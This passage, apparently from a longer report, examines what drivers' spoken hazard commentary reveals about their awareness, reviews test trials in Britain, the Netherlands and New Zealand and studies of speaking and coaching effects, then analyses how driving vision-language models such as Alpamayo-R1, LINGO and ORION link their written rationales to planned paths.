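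Hearing the words is much more informative. Suppose that when the ordinary learner on the quiet road hasn't noticed a cyclist, they still say "cyclist on the left" 5% of the time, perhaps out of habit. If the examiner hears the sentence when a cyclist is there, the chance that the learner missed the cyclist falls from 10% to about 1%. This depends on learners rarely saying the phrase without having noticed a cyclist. If a learner recited it at every junction, hearing it would be no evidence that they had noticed one.

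Omission rates also vary between people for reasons unrelated to the road. The police instructors whom Helman interviewed thought that learning commentary mainly required being able to do several things at once and not being shy. Police trainees rated the difficulty of commentary at 3.9 out of 5 when they started and 2.1 after some experience. An examiner who meets a candidate for the first time usually can't know which row of the table applies. British driving examiners interviewed in 2005 said, among other problems, that learners would find commentary hard to master and would struggle to comment on hazards because they struggled to perceive them, either of which would leave them silent.

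### Skills that are hard to put into words

So far the driver has noticed the cyclist but not mentioned it. Some of what guides a skilled driver may be impossible to report even with plenty of time. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking about the clutch, and would have to slow down or watch their own feet to describe it. In Ericsson and Simon's explanation, the intermediate steps of a task stop passing through attention with practice, so only the result is left to report. An expert's commentary could therefore be less detailed than a beginner's in places where the expert drives better.

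Gugerty (1997) showed people animated traffic, with views to the front and rear, and had them avoid vehicles that were driving dangerously. How well they recalled the other cars' positions correlated only moderately with how well they manoeuvred. Helman suggests that some of what guided the manoeuvring may have been unavailable to awareness.

Shanks and St John (1994) explained such mismatches more cautiously. People may be fully aware of what guides them, but the test of awareness may be less sensitive than the test of performance, or may cover something slightly different. Helman's learner who slowed for the legs underneath the lorry, but answered "Nothing" when asked about the lorry, was asked about the wrong thing. Helman also gives an example of an insensitive test. A learner going straight on at a two-lane roundabout should be in the left lane, but keeps to the right to avoid the car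 behind, which is very close and about to overtake on the left. A few minutes later, the examiner asks what the learner remembers of the hazards at the roundabout. The learner has forgotten the other car, and the examiner records a mistake in lane choice.

Gugerty's moderate correlation also fits this account. Recalling the positions of several cars is difficult, and some people will have forgotten positions they used correctly a few seconds earlier.

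There is also some evidence that spotting hazards never becomes as automatic as changing gear. In an experiment by McKenna and Farrand, experienced drivers did worse at a hazard perception test when they had to produce random numbers at the same time, and their performance dropped more than novices' did. If anticipating hazards were automatic for them, the second task should have made little difference. The effort required suggests that a good part of anticipation involves attention, so drivers could in principle report that part. It is therefore reasonable to expect an expert to say "cyclist on the left," but not to explain fully why they chose a particular speed or position.

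### Asking after the event

Delayed commentary spares the driver from talking while steering and lets the examiner ask about things the driver didn't mention, which gets answers in some cases. But it relies on memory, and drivers forget some details of the traffic sooner than others.

Chapman and Underwood found that drivers asked to recall accidents and near misses over two weeks were most likely to forget the near misses they had considered least serious. Two weeks is much longer than any driving test, but Chapman and Groeger (1992) found distortions after a delay that Helman estimates at 15 to 30 minutes. People remembered moderately arousing situations best, and very dull or very alarming ones less well. As situations became more arousing, people also remembered more of what was at the centre of the event and less of what was at the edges. For example, if a lorry pulls out in front of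 a learner who is passing a cyclist, the learner may describe the lorry in detail ten minutes later but leave out the cyclist, whom they had seen and given plenty of room. Helman points out that examiners may most want to ask about the events that drivers recall least well.

Drivers questioned afterwards leave out what they have forgotten and may invent details when they reconstruct what happened. They also know by then how the situation turned out. A learner who noticed the cyclist only when level with her can truthfully say "there was a cyclist on the left", and the examiner can't tell that the learner noticed her three seconds too late. Running commentary preserves some information about timing because the driver makes each remark at a particular moment, but delayed commentary loses nearly all of it. Asking about hazards at a roundabout can also prompt the driver to think of hazards that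 roundabouts usually have.

Letting somebody else drive avoids both the dual-task problem and the delay. Evans and Macdonald (2002) drove beginners with different amounts of experience around a course in Adelaide, by day or by night, while the beginners commented from the passenger seat. At night, reflective objects drew attention and turned up in the commentaries, even those of people who had not yet started learning to drive. This is a good way to study what beginners look at, but it doesn't show whether they would notice as much while steering, which a driving test needs to find out.

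Delayed commentary is therefore most useful soon after an ordinary event, when the examiner asks what was there and doesn't need to know exactly when the driver saw it. A question such as "Why did you slow down?" is harder to answer because the driver has to explain a cause as well as remember the event.

### British and Dutch trials

In 2008 Helman advised the British testing agency that commentary driving was unsuitable as a pass-or-fail test and for learners who were in control of the car. Giving a commentary could impair their driving, and learners might neglect the commentary to concentrate on driving or be unable to put what they knew into words. Helman thought delayed commentary was more promising as an informal check, provided that examiners could standardise it and ask about the kind of knowledge that people can express.

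Vissers and colleagues (2008) reached a similar conclusion in a Dutch pilot that tried adding commentary driving and questions from the examiner to the practical test. Everybody involved found commentary very hard for learners and agreed that it was not feasible for assessment, though it might be useful in training. Candidates and examiners preferred the questions, but candidates with language difficulties could struggle to answer well, and examiners might interpret the same answer differently.

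The British agency then tested delayed commentary. *From taking direction to taking control* (Helman, Vandrevala and Hutchins, 2010) reports a trial with 100 learners who were ready to take their test. Each learner stopped before a bend on a residential road with parked cars and side entrances, and listed the hazards they would consider before driving on. Each also drove through a roundabout, pulled over, and described the hazards they had considered there. Two examiners rated the answers from one (extremely poor) to five (extremely good).

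The average was just above the middle of the scale, so learners could clearly name relevant hazards when they weren't driving. Answers given before the situation were significantly better than answers given after it. Forgetting could explain this, but the answers were also about two different places, and learners could see the first while they talked about it. A residential bend may also be easier to describe than a roundabout.

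Learners who were more extraverted or less agreeable also gave better answers about the roundabout. Age, gender and ethnicity made no detectable difference. Nothing in the results suggests that extraverts had seen more at the roundabout, and it seems more likely that they were more willing to talk about it. If so, an examiner marking the answers would partly have been marking that willingness.

Delayed commentary could also distract learners from driving. Learners, instructors and examiners all reported that some learners were still thinking about their answers after they had driven off again. They also worried about test nerves and about candidates learning answers in advance. Examiners would have had difficulty marking the answers objectively because no two roundabouts are the same on the day of the test. Helman and colleagues recommended against making the exercises a formal part of the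 test, although most instructors wanted them in training. For assessment, the researchers preferred the theory test, where every candidate can face the same question.

### New Zealand's spoken hazard test

New Zealand goes further than Britain or the Netherlands by marking candidates on what they say. In the version of its full licence test that Helman described in 2008, candidates in built-up areas stopped after certain manoeuvres and named the main hazards they had noticed. Their answers had to match the hazards the examiner had noted. On faster roads, they described hazards as they drove. Nobody had carried out a major evaluation of the test since a basic one when it began.

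Candidates now report hazards only while driving. In *Hazard detection skills*, Drive asks them to name the hazard, say where it is and describe their response. For oncoming traffic, "oncoming traffic" and "keeping left to keep a safe distance" is enough. Answers this short should reduce the load on the driver, but Drive warns coaches that describing hazards aloud can be hard.

The rules also determine which omissions count. Under the *Full licence test guide (class 1)*, a hazard is something moving, or potentially moving, that the candidate could realistically collide with during the manoeuvre. Road signs, intersections and parked vehicles without occupants are not hazards. A candidate may notice that an empty parked lorry is blocking the view of a crossing, which is important, but doesn't have to mention the lorry itself. The examiner is also unlikely to have time for conversation, so a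 candidate who saw a cyclist and said nothing may not get a chance to explain.

However, the examiner also watches how the candidate drives. Detecting hazards and responding to them are two of the six items the examiner can mark on a task, along with observation, signalling, choosing gaps and following distance. A candidate who checks the mirror, turns to look and gives a cyclist plenty of room has given good evidence of seeing the cyclist, whatever they said. A poor commentary is therefore less of a problem in this test than in one that relied on speech, though a quiet candidate still loses marks.

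In January 2027, the hazard part will move into the restricted test, and drivers will no longer have to take a second practical test to get a full licence, according to NZTA's *Changes to getting a car licence*. SunLive's *Full licence test scrapped for most Kiwis* (2026) reports that the full practical test will remain for people converting overseas licences. NZTA plans to review the restricted test, so the details could still change.

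The move shifts commentary to much less experienced drivers. At present, candidates under 25 have normally held a restricted licence, which allows them to drive alone, for at least a year before they have to give a commentary. From January, the candidates will be learners, who have only been allowed to drive with a supervisor. Helman advised Britain against asking learners to comment while driving, and by the reasoning above their silences will also be harder to interpret. According to the Ministry of Transport's *Improvements to the Graduated Driver Licensing System*, only about half of candidates passed the restricted test in 2024, when it did not yet include commentary.

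The government had other reasons for the change. It wanted to make licences cheaper and easier to get, and it saw testing hazard perception earlier as a way to offset any risk from dropping the full test. The Ministry of Transport's *Final Regulatory Impact Statement* supports this with a Queensland study in which drivers who failed a hazard perception test were 25% more likely to crash in the following year. That result is a reason to test hazard perception before people drive alone. But the Queensland test used video, so the study doesn't show whether a learner's spoken remarks measure hazard perception well enough to decide who gets a licence.

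## What speaking and coaching do to hazard perception

Under New Zealand's new rules, learners will practise naming hazards aloud before the restricted test, then have to name them while driving during the test. The practice might make them better at spotting hazards, but talking while driving might make them worse. Either way, they would notice different things during the test than when driving alone in silence. Psychologists have measured both effects, mostly by showing people video clips.

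Coaching is any training that shapes what a driver says, whether or not it changes what the driver notices. It includes listening to an expert's commentary and practising one's own.

### Competition for mental resources

To measure a dual-task cost, researchers have people do two tasks separately and then together. If performance on either task drops when people do both, the tasks are probably competing for the same mental resources. Helman explains this competition using a model that the psychologist Christopher Wickens published in 1984. In Wickens's model, people have several pools of mental resources. Looking draws on a different pool from listening, for example, and perceiving something draws on a different pool from choosing a response to it. The more two tasks need the same pools at the same time, the more they interfere with each other.

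A hands-free phone call can interfere with spotting hazards, even though the call uses the ears and hazards mostly reach the eyes, because both tasks also involve thinking and choosing responses. Helman cites a simulator experiment by Lee, Lee and Boyle (2007) in which drivers answered spoken questions about information they had heard earlier. The drivers paid less attention to pedestrians in potentially hazardous positions while they were answering, but not while they were only listening.

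A driver giving a commentary is speaking nearly all the time, so by this reasoning the commentary should interfere heavily with driving. But the commentary is about the road, and a driver who has worked out that a pedestrian may step out has already done most of the thinking needed to say so. We can't tell from Wickens's model which of these matters more, because it doesn't predict how much a particular commentary will take from each pool.

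Spotting hazards takes mental resources that another task can use up. *The role of automaticity in driving* (McKenna and Farrand, 1999), which reports the random-number experiment mentioned earlier, compared 18 novices who had driven for less than three years with 18 people who had driven for more than ten. Participants took one button-press hazard test on its own and another while doing the random-number task. According to Helman, the second task lowered novices' scores by about 10% and experienced drivers' scores by about 25%. So even experienced drivers, for whom driving has become easy, may spot hazards less well while talking.

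These percentages don't apply to commentary, though. Random numbers have nothing to do with the road, and producing them is hard because the speaker has to keep avoiding familiar sequences. Researchers have to test commentary itself to find out how much it interferes with hazard perception.

### Commentary during a hazard test

*Producing a commentary slows concurrent hazard perception responses* (Young, Chapman and Crundall, 2014) reports two experiments. In the first, people who gave a live commentary during a hazard perception test responded significantly later than an untrained group who stayed silent. In the second, the researchers tried to reduce the load by having some participants give a shorter commentary. People giving either kind of commentary were still slower and less accurate than people who stayed silent, and the researchers found no difference between the full and shortened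 commentaries. Candidates in New Zealand can also keep their hazard reports very short, but this result suggests that doing so may not prevent slower and less accurate responses.

The researchers also tracked participants' eyes. Speakers had shorter fixations (pauses in which the eye rests on one spot), but they looked at the hazard no later than silent participants did. The delay therefore seems to have arisen after they looked. They may have taken longer to recognise the hazard, or recognised it at the usual time but pressed the button late.

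An earlier experiment by Crundall and Underwood (1997) found that giving spoken reports made no difference to hazard perception or to the average length of fixations. Licensed drivers watched a hazard perception test while giving either natural reports or restricted ones of one or two words about whatever they were attending to. Helman doubts that the test was sensitive enough to detect a difference. Researchers usually check that a hazard test can separate novices from experienced drivers, and Crundall and Underwood reported no such check. Helman adds that people who can talk without impairing their hazard perception in front of a screen might not manage it while also controlling a car.

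Helman counts what Crundall and Underwood tested as commentary driving, but Young and colleagues classify it as Hughes and Cole's simpler method, which requires neither continuous talk nor predictions. If Young and colleagues are right, the two sets of results are compatible, and the harm to hazard perception comes from something that full commentary adds to simple description. But Helman's objection still applies, so Crundall and Underwood's experiment is weak evidence that even simple description does no harm.

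In the 2014 experiments, the speakers had watched a video with an expert's commentary before they gave their own, but the silent control group had not, so the researchers could not separate the effect of speaking from the effect of coaching. They thought it unlikely, though, that listening to an expert had slowed anyone down.

### Separating speaking from coaching

A 2017 experiment by Young and colleagues tested coaching and speaking both separately and together. They randomly assigned 48 licensed drivers, with an average age of 20, to four groups. Everyone watched the same 30-minute film of a drive and pressed a key whenever they saw a hazard. Two groups were coached by hearing an experienced commentary driver describe the drive, while the other two watched with the sound off. Everyone then took three blocks of hazard perception clips, each about seven minutes long with ten hazards. One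 coached group and one uncoached group gave a commentary during the first two blocks, while the other two groups stayed silent. Nobody spoke during the third block.

The table compares coached with uncoached drivers, first among those who stayed silent and then among those who spoke.

| Coached drivers compared with uncoached drivers | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 (everyone silent) |
|---|---|---|---|
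| Silent groups: hazards identified | More | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Silent groups: response time | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Speaking groups: hazards identified | Fewer | Fewer | No significant difference |
| Speaking groups: response time | Slower | Slower | No significant difference |

Coached speakers took about 0.4 seconds longer to respond in the blocks where they had to talk. A car at 30 miles per hour travels more than five metres in that time. In the five-second scoring window of the invented lorry clip, a 0.4-second delay would lower the score by 8 points out of 100, which is about the gap between learners and experienced drivers in the validation of the British test. The comparison is rough because the clips and windows differ, but the delay is large enough to matter to a score.

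Uncoached drivers who gave a commentary identified about as many hazards as uncoached drivers who stayed silent, and responded about as quickly. This suggests that talking is not the whole problem. Young and colleagues write in their abstract that producing a live commentary harms hazard perception "even after practice", but their results show this only for people who had first heard the expert.

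Young and colleagues suggest that coaching made speaking more demanding because coached speakers made more predictions about what other road users would do. Fixations shortened by a similar amount in both speaking groups, so the researchers think both groups probably talked a similar amount, which makes the content of the commentary the more likely difference. But they had told the uncoached speakers to speak continuously and to say what might happen, with examples such as "pedestrian could step out". The uncoached speakers may well have ignored these instructions and left out predictions, but the researchers did not analyse what anyone said. Another possibility is that coached speakers were trying to sound like the expert, which would have added the work of comparing their own words with a remembered example.

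The groups were also small. The researchers excluded two people for not following the instructions and two for pressing the key too often, which left 9 to 12 people in each group for the analysis of responses. Both people who pressed too often were coached speakers. Excluding them left nine people in that group, which produced the main result, and may have made it look somewhat more hesitant than coached speakers generally are. The finding that speaking did not impair uncoached speakers is also uncertain, since a comparison of 12 people with 12 others would miss a large effect about half the time.

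Commentary impaired hazard perception no less in the second block than in the first, but that was after only about seven minutes of practice. Police trainees practise for far longer, so the experiment can't rule out that they eventually learn to give commentary without this impairment. Even so, the police instructors Helman interviewed thought that commentary interferes with driving.

It is also unclear whether coached speakers noticed hazards later or only pressed the button later. They looked at the hazards as often as the other groups and for as long in total. Some may have said "pedestrian, might step out" and only then remembered to press. If so, their commentary was a better record of their awareness than the button. They also identified fewer hazards. Slow pressing is less likely to explain this, because the scoring windows allowed for unusually slow responses, but somebody who has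 just announced a hazard could also forget to press at all. The researchers could have checked this by comparing the time of each remark with the time of each press.

Nobody in these experiments was driving. A driver on the road can slow down to make up for the extra load, or stop talking when the road gets busy. Bowdich and Groeger's experiment suggested that people tend to sacrifice the talking. But steering and changing gear also take up mental resources, so commentary could equally impair hazard perception more on the road. Young and colleagues advise drivers not to practise commentary on the road without an expert to supervise them. In its 2001 handbook, which Helman cites, the New South Wales road authority instead encouraged newly licensed drivers to practise commentary at the wheel, and did not mention overload.

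### What coached drivers do better

In the 2017 experiment, the only benefit of coaching was that silent drivers identified more hazards in the first block. Other researchers have found larger benefits, but some used measures that also reward better descriptions.

In *Video-based road commentary training improves hazard perception*, Isler, Starkey and Williamson (2009) tested 24 drivers aged 18 or 19 and eight older, more experienced drivers. While watching traffic videos, participants simulated steering by using a mouse to keep a moving dot inside a square. They also clicked whenever they saw an immediate hazard and then said what it was. Between two sets of clips, eight of the young drivers practised commentary on 12 further videos. The other 16 watched either those videos in silence or television advertisements with the sound off.

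The trained young drivers identified 73.1% of hazards before training and 77.2% afterwards, while the untrained young drivers' scores fell from 76.3% to 62.5%. Isler and colleagues attributed the fall to harder clips in the second set. This is plausible, because the experienced drivers' scores also fell, from 87.5% to 75.0%, although they had practised commentary too. Isler and colleagues concluded that training had brought young drivers up to the level of experienced ones. That is true of the final scores, but the young drivers caught up mostly because the experienced drivers' scores dropped.

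Some of the large gap between trained and untrained young drivers, almost 15 points, could have come from trained drivers getting better at putting hazards into words quickly while tracking a dot. The training consisted of naming hazards, and a click counted only if the participant then named the hazard correctly. Response times don't settle this, because the paper gives two different averages for the trained young drivers after training. One is 6.83 seconds, well below the untrained group's 7.65 seconds. The other is 7.66 seconds, which would mean that training made no difference to speed.

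In *Proactive Listening to a Training Commentary improves Hazard Prediction* (Castro, Ventsislavova and colleagues, 2016), 121 Spanish drivers watched clips that stopped just before a hazard developed. They then wrote down what the hazard was, where it was and what would happen next, for up to six points per clip. About half then spent eight minutes watching the full versions of the same clips with an expert's commentary, while the rest took a break. The trained drivers' average score rose from 2.19 on the first set of clips to 3.05 on a second set, while the untrained drivers' average rose from 2.3 to 2.6.

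Again, some of the improvement may be in the descriptions. "Red car in the left lane" earned two points and "a car on the left" earned one, so somebody who had just heard eight minutes of detailed description might score higher by copying its style. The location question would have been a useful check, because participants answered it by marking a cross on a picture. But Castro and colleagues report only the effect of experience for each question, not the effect of training. The trained drivers, unlike the untrained ones, also found out how the first clips had ended, and that feedback could have taught them something even without a commentary.

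Two other experiments used measures that don't depend on words. *The effects of road commentary training on novice drivers' visual search behaviour* (Cantwell, Isler and Starkey, 2013) tested 20 learners with an average age of 16.6. Ten of them heard examples of expert commentary and then practised their own over 12 videos, while the other ten watched the same videos as if they were the driver. Both groups then took a test in which they clicked on hazards. The trained learners identified 84.9% of hazards and the others 63.9%, although the two groups had been similar before training. The trained learners' gaze also settled on more separate areas of the scene, including places where hazards were likely to appear, such as parked cars near schools. They used their mirrors no more than before. The study was small and preliminary, but because learners clicked on hazards instead of describing them,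 it is better evidence that coaching can change what people notice.

Crundall, Andrews and colleagues (2010) measured driving itself in *Commentary training improves responsiveness to hazards in a driving simulator*. Learners drove a virtual route with nine hazards, and one group then had commentary training. When the learners drove again, the trained group had fewer crashes than the control group and slowed and braked earlier when approaching hazards. The untrained learners drove as though the hazards had surprised them. The training helped more with some types of hazard than with others.

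Coaching may make drivers brake earlier by lowering their threshold for responding, without helping them notice hazards any sooner. This was the better explanation for trained drivers in the signal-detection study discussed earlier. A learner who used to see a pedestrian by the kerb and wait might now see her at the same moment and brake. That would make the learner a safer driver, and it may be the most useful thing coaching does. But a researcher who took the earlier braking as a measure of awareness would wrongly conclude that the learner had got better at seeing hazards.

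### Was it the commentary?

When a coached group does better than a control group, the commentary may not be the reason. The control groups in most of these studies watched a silent video, watched something irrelevant or took a break. Young and colleagues point out that people in such groups have little reason to pay attention or expect to improve. Coached participants might do better because they believe they have been trained, as patients sometimes improve on a placebo, or because they have spent half an hour looking for hazards while the control group watched a film.

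Young and colleagues tried to remove both advantages. They told the uncoached groups that the silent film was training in how to drive safely, and had them press a key for every hazard. With this control, the only remaining benefit of coaching was the gain in accuracy in the first block. In the third block, when everyone was silent, coached and uncoached drivers differed by only 0.06 standard deviations. Young and colleagues contrast this with differences of more than one standard deviation in earlier studies, including that of Isler and colleagues.

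The new result doesn't overturn the old ones. Young and colleagues calculated that they had an 83% chance of detecting a large difference of 0.8 standard deviations in the third block, but that figure is for a one-sided test. With the more usual two-sided test, the chance is about 73%, and it falls to a little over a third for a medium difference of 0.5 standard deviations. Everyone had also searched for 20 hazards in the first two blocks, so the uncoached drivers had had time to catch up by the third. All the participants had been licensed for at least a year, and learners may have more to gain from coaching, although they gained the least in Castro and colleagues' experiment.

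A larger experiment by Wetton and colleagues (2013) helps to separate expectation from engagement. They gave 233 novice drivers either one of four kinds of video training or a placebo. Young and colleagues describe the placebo as adding safety information unrelated to hazards. One training group practised predicting what would happen next in a clip, another listened to an expert commentary, a third listened to the commentary and also produced their own, and the fourth did all three. Immediately afterwards, all four groups responded to hazards faster than the placebo group. According to Castro and colleagues, the combined training worked best and the prediction exercises alone worked least well.

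Since the placebo group had also received some training, expectation alone is unlikely to explain the gains. Engagement still could explain them, because only the other four groups had worked on hazards. The commentary seemed to add something to plain practice, as it helped more than the prediction exercises. Producing a commentary added no significant benefit to hearing one, but the participants had to produce theirs silently, so the researchers couldn't tell whether they had done it properly, or at all. In the 2017 experiment, where people spoke aloud, earlier practice at speaking also made no difference to their scores in the final silent block. Producing a commentary doesn't seem to have been essential in Castro and colleagues' experiment either, since the drivers only listened.

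The evidence suggests that coaching works mainly by getting people to search the road for hazards. Meir and colleagues (2014), whom Young and colleagues cite, found something similar without using commentary. Young drivers who had practised responding to hazards did better a week later than those who had only studied a tutorial, and adding a shortened tutorial to the practice brought no significant further gain. If commentary helps in training mostly because it keeps people looking, an instructor might get much the same result by having them press a button when they spot a hazard. Commentary would still have the advantage of giving the instructor something to correct.

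### How long the gains last

Among the silent drivers in the 2017 experiment, the advantage from coaching had disappeared by the second block, after about seven minutes of clips. When Wetton and colleagues retested their novices after a week, all the effects had shrunk considerably, but the benefit of the full package was still significant. Broader courses have produced longer-lasting gains. Isler and colleagues cite a study by Chapman, Underwood and Roberts (2002) that combined commentary with training in anticipation and visual search. Some of the changes in young drivers' eye movements were still measurable in the laboratory three to six months later. In *Further down the road*, Horswill, Hill and colleagues found that an online hazard perception course had a lasting effect on novices' skill. Because these courses combined several kinds of training, it is impossible to say how much of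 the lasting benefit came from commentary.

It is unclear whether any of this training prevents crashes. Gregersen (1994) followed learner drivers in Sweden for two years after training that included commentary driving. Helman reports that the trained drivers had more accidents than the control group in the first year and fewer in the second. Gregersen suggested that new drivers were still too busy controlling the car to use the techniques, and could benefit from them only once steering and changing gear took less effort.

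That explanation fits the idea of limited mental resources and might account for a lack of benefit in the first year, but it doesn't clearly explain why trained drivers did worse than untrained ones. Perhaps they tried to use the techniques anyway and overloaded themselves. Training could also have made them overconfident, a recognised worry with driver training, although Horswill and colleagues found no evidence that their own course raised drivers' confidence. Gregersen's drivers learned other things besides commentary, so commentary may not have caused either the harm in the first year or the benefit in the second. The reversal is still a reason for caution about drivers who have just finished a commentary course, because they could give better commentary on test day and then drive worse for a year.

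### What a fuller commentary can mean

Isler and colleagues' experiment allows a direct comparison between commentary and hazard perception, though they collected the data for another purpose. Before training, the experienced drivers identified clearly more of the hazards in the dual task than the young drivers who were about to be trained. When both groups then commented on the practice videos, the experienced drivers mentioned 111 hazards on average and the young drivers 115. A count of the remarks would not have shown that the experienced drivers had just done much better at finding hazards.

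Each group had only eight people, and they didn't have to track the dot while giving their commentaries. Isler and colleagues think the young drivers could search the road efficiently without the tracking task. That may be right, but the young drivers may also have mentioned more of what they saw, including things that the experienced drivers noticed but considered too trivial to report.

The same ambiguity arises when one driver's commentary becomes fuller after coaching. Suppose a learner passes 20 hazards, notices 14 and mentions 7. After coaching, the learner mentions 9. The table gives three hypothetical explanations. In all three, for simplicity, the learner has noticed every hazard they mention.

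| Situation | Noticed while speaking | Would have noticed in silence | Mentioned | Missed, out of those not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before coaching | 14 | 14 | 7 | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Coaching has improved seeing | 18 | 18 | 9 | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Coaching has improved only the words | 14 | 14 | 9 | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Coaching has made speaking costlier | 12 | 14 | 9 | 8 of 11 (73%) |

After coaching, the examiner hears nine remarks in all three cases. If the learner now sees more hazards, they have probably noticed any hazard they don't mention. If speaking now distracts the learner more, they have probably missed an unmentioned hazard, even though the commentary sounds better than before. The effects can also occur together. For example, a learner may get better at spotting hazards in silence but lose that improvement when they start talking. If the assumption in the table fails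 and the learner has picked up some stock phrases, the nine remarks don't show that the learner noticed nine hazards.

A hazard test that requires no words, taken in silence before and after coaching, would show whether the learner had become better at responding to hazards. Repeating the test while the learner gives a commentary would show how much speaking impairs those responses. To find out how much of what the learner notices is mentioned in the commentary, a researcher would also have to match the remarks to the hazards one by one. None of these experiments did all three. Isler and colleagues recorded what people said but had no test that could be taken without speaking. Young and colleagues tested people both speaking and silent but did not analyse what they said.

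## How a driving model produces its commentary

When a learner driver says "pedestrian, might step out", the instructor can't trace the remark back through the learner's brain to find out whether the same glimpse of the pedestrian also led the learner to brake. The developer of a driving model has an advantage, because they decided which parts of the network feed which others. Those connections determine what the commentary could have affected, and in some designs it could not have affected the driving at all. They don't show whether a remark is accurate or whether it made the car slow down.

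### From camera image to planned path

Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 uses the usual method, in which a vision encoder converts each camera image into tokens, lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside words. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia's paper on the model, an image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens, so each token represents roughly a square of 28 by 28 pixels. A distant pedestrian's legs, visible under a parked lorry, might fill only part of one square. If the encoder doesn't capture them, the later stages can't recover them from that image, and any mention of a pedestrian will be a guess.

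The language model combines the image tokens with a record of the car's recent movement. The numbers it computes are its internal representation, which is where any noticing of the pedestrian has to happen. The model then writes its rationale one token at a time (a text token is a word or part of a word). Finally, a smaller network called the path decoder starts from random noise and refines it in a few steps into accelerations and curvatures for the next 6.4 seconds. In symbols, where ~ means "drawn from":

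words ~ p(words | images, motion)

path ~ p(path | images, motion, words)

In the second line, the path decoder receives both the words and what the language model has extracted from the images and the motion. It could therefore produce a sensible path without using the words, so they are uncertain evidence about the driving.

### Four designs

Developers have connected words to driving in four main ways. A separate commentator describes the drive while another system controls the car. A words-first model writes its rationale, then uses it as one input for planning a path. A shared-state model produces the words and the path from the same internal representation. A silent model learns from explanations during training but writes none when it drives.

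LINGO-1, which the British company Wayve released in September 2023, was a commentator separate from the system that drove the car. Wayve's announcement, *Robot car talk*, calls it "open-loop", meaning that its output didn't control the car. That conflicts with the news site The Decoder's description of LINGO-1 as inserting textual logic between perception and action, as a words-first model would. Wayve suggested asking it, "Why did you slow down?", but the "you" is misleading because a different system slowed the car. If LINGO-1's commentary is well grounded, a remark about a pedestrian shows that the pedestrian was visible and that LINGO-1 detected them, but not that the driving network did. The remark would be better evidence if LINGO-1 worked from the driving network's internal activity and not just from the camera images, although it could still misdescribe that activity.

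A separate commentator can still help engineers. If it mentions a pedestrian and the car doesn't slow down, somebody should look at the recording.

LINGO-2 followed in 2024, and this time the same system drove and talked. Wayve's *Driving with Language* describes a vision model joined to a language model, which together predict a path and comment on the driving decisions. In it, Wayve says that LINGO-2 "deeply links" language with driving, but not whether the path depends on the words (a words-first model) or both simply come out of the same network (a shared-state model).

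AutoVLA, from the University of California, Los Angeles, is a clear example of a model that writes its reasoning before it produces a path. To build it, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025) added 2,048 action tokens to a language model's vocabulary, each standing for half a second of movement. The model writes its reasoning in ordinary text, then produces ten action tokens, which make up a five-second path. The Alpamayo models also write the words first, but use a separate decoder to produce the path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* reports that Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 share this architecture, and that the versions tested differed only in the later stages of training.

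When the model writes its commentary before its path, the commentary can't be an explanation invented to fit the finished path. But the visual evidence for slowing down is already in the model's internal representation before it writes anything. The model could in effect have already chosen to slow down, and then written the words that usually go with slowing down. The words could affect the path because they come first, but only experiments can show whether they do.

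A words-first model also complicates the requirement that producing the words shouldn't change the driving. An examiner wants the learner to drive as they would in silence, but a words-first model's rationale is supposed to influence the path. Its developer instead has to make sure that the model writes its rationales the same way on the road as in the tests.

ORION comes from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the electric-car business of Xiaomi. As described by Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ORION*, its language model answers questions about the scene, its recent history and the right action, and then produces a single "planning token". A planner generates the path from the numbers that represent this token:

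planning token ~ p(planning token | scene, history, question, answers)

path ~ p(path | planning token)

The planner does not take the answers as input, so they can influence the path only by changing the planning token. This makes ORION partly a words-first model. It is also a shared-state model, because the token can carry camera information that did not pass through the answers. If an answer mentions a pedestrian and is grounded, the information was present in the same network that produced the planning token. That is better evidence than a separate commentator can give, though the information may have been lost when it was compressed into one token.

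Sharing a state also makes a negative result harder to interpret. If a researcher deletes the pedestrian from ORION's answers and the path stays the same, the car may still be slowing for the pedestrian, because the information may have reached the planner without going through the words.

AutoVLA itself becomes a silent model in what Zhou and colleagues call its fast mode, where it writes a fixed phrase saying that no reasoning is needed and generates the path directly. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) describes a similar model that learns from reasoning data but generates its whole path in one parallel step. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 130 methods, suggest that written reasoning may be most useful as a scaffold during training. The explanations a silent model learned from show what its developer tried to teach it, but they are not evidence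 that it has noticed the pedestrian in front of it now. If the model also has a mode that writes its reasoning, the developer can replay a recording of the drive in that mode, but the commentary describes the replay, and the model may have worked differently during the silent drive.

There is some evidence that explanations improve driving. ORION completed 44.7% of its simulated routes when Fu and colleagues trained it on planning alone, and 54.6% when they also trained it to answer questions. *Alpamayo-R1* compared two Nvidia models on challenging scenes, one trained on paths alone and the other on paths and explanations. The closest of six predicted paths was on average 0.99 metres from the recorded path for the first model and 0.87 metres for the second. But the second model also wrote explanations when it was tested, so the comparison doesn't show whether it would have predicted paths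 as well without writing them.

### Where the training words come from

Wayve trained LINGO-1 on recordings of expert drivers who commentated as they drove. Each remark is tied to a particular moment, but the recordings also have the faults of human commentary. Drivers say less when the road is busy, so a model that imitates them may learn to do the same, even though writing a sentence takes it no longer at a junction than on an empty road. A driver may also mention a siren, or a cyclist seen in a mirror, that the cameras did not record. The model would then learn to mention things it has no visual evidence for.

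Nvidia instead had people write explanations afterwards for part of Alpamayo-R1's training data. An annotator first watches the two seconds before a driving decision and lists anything that might affect it. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, chooses the manoeuvre from a fixed list and writes an explanation using only the causes already listed, plus any relevant route or traffic rules. This stops the annotator from attributing braking to a pedestrian who appeared only after the car began to brake, a kind of mistake that *Alpamayo-R1* reports in earlier datasets. Some of those datasets also gave uninformative reasons such as "sunny weather" and "wide roads".

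The annotators still don't know why the driver braked. Like the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's research, they can name only a plausible cause. If a driver slowed because of a strange engine noise while a pedestrian was standing at the kerb, an annotator would probably write that the car was slowing for the pedestrian. Separating the past from the future can't prevent this mistake, because the pedestrian was in view at the right time.

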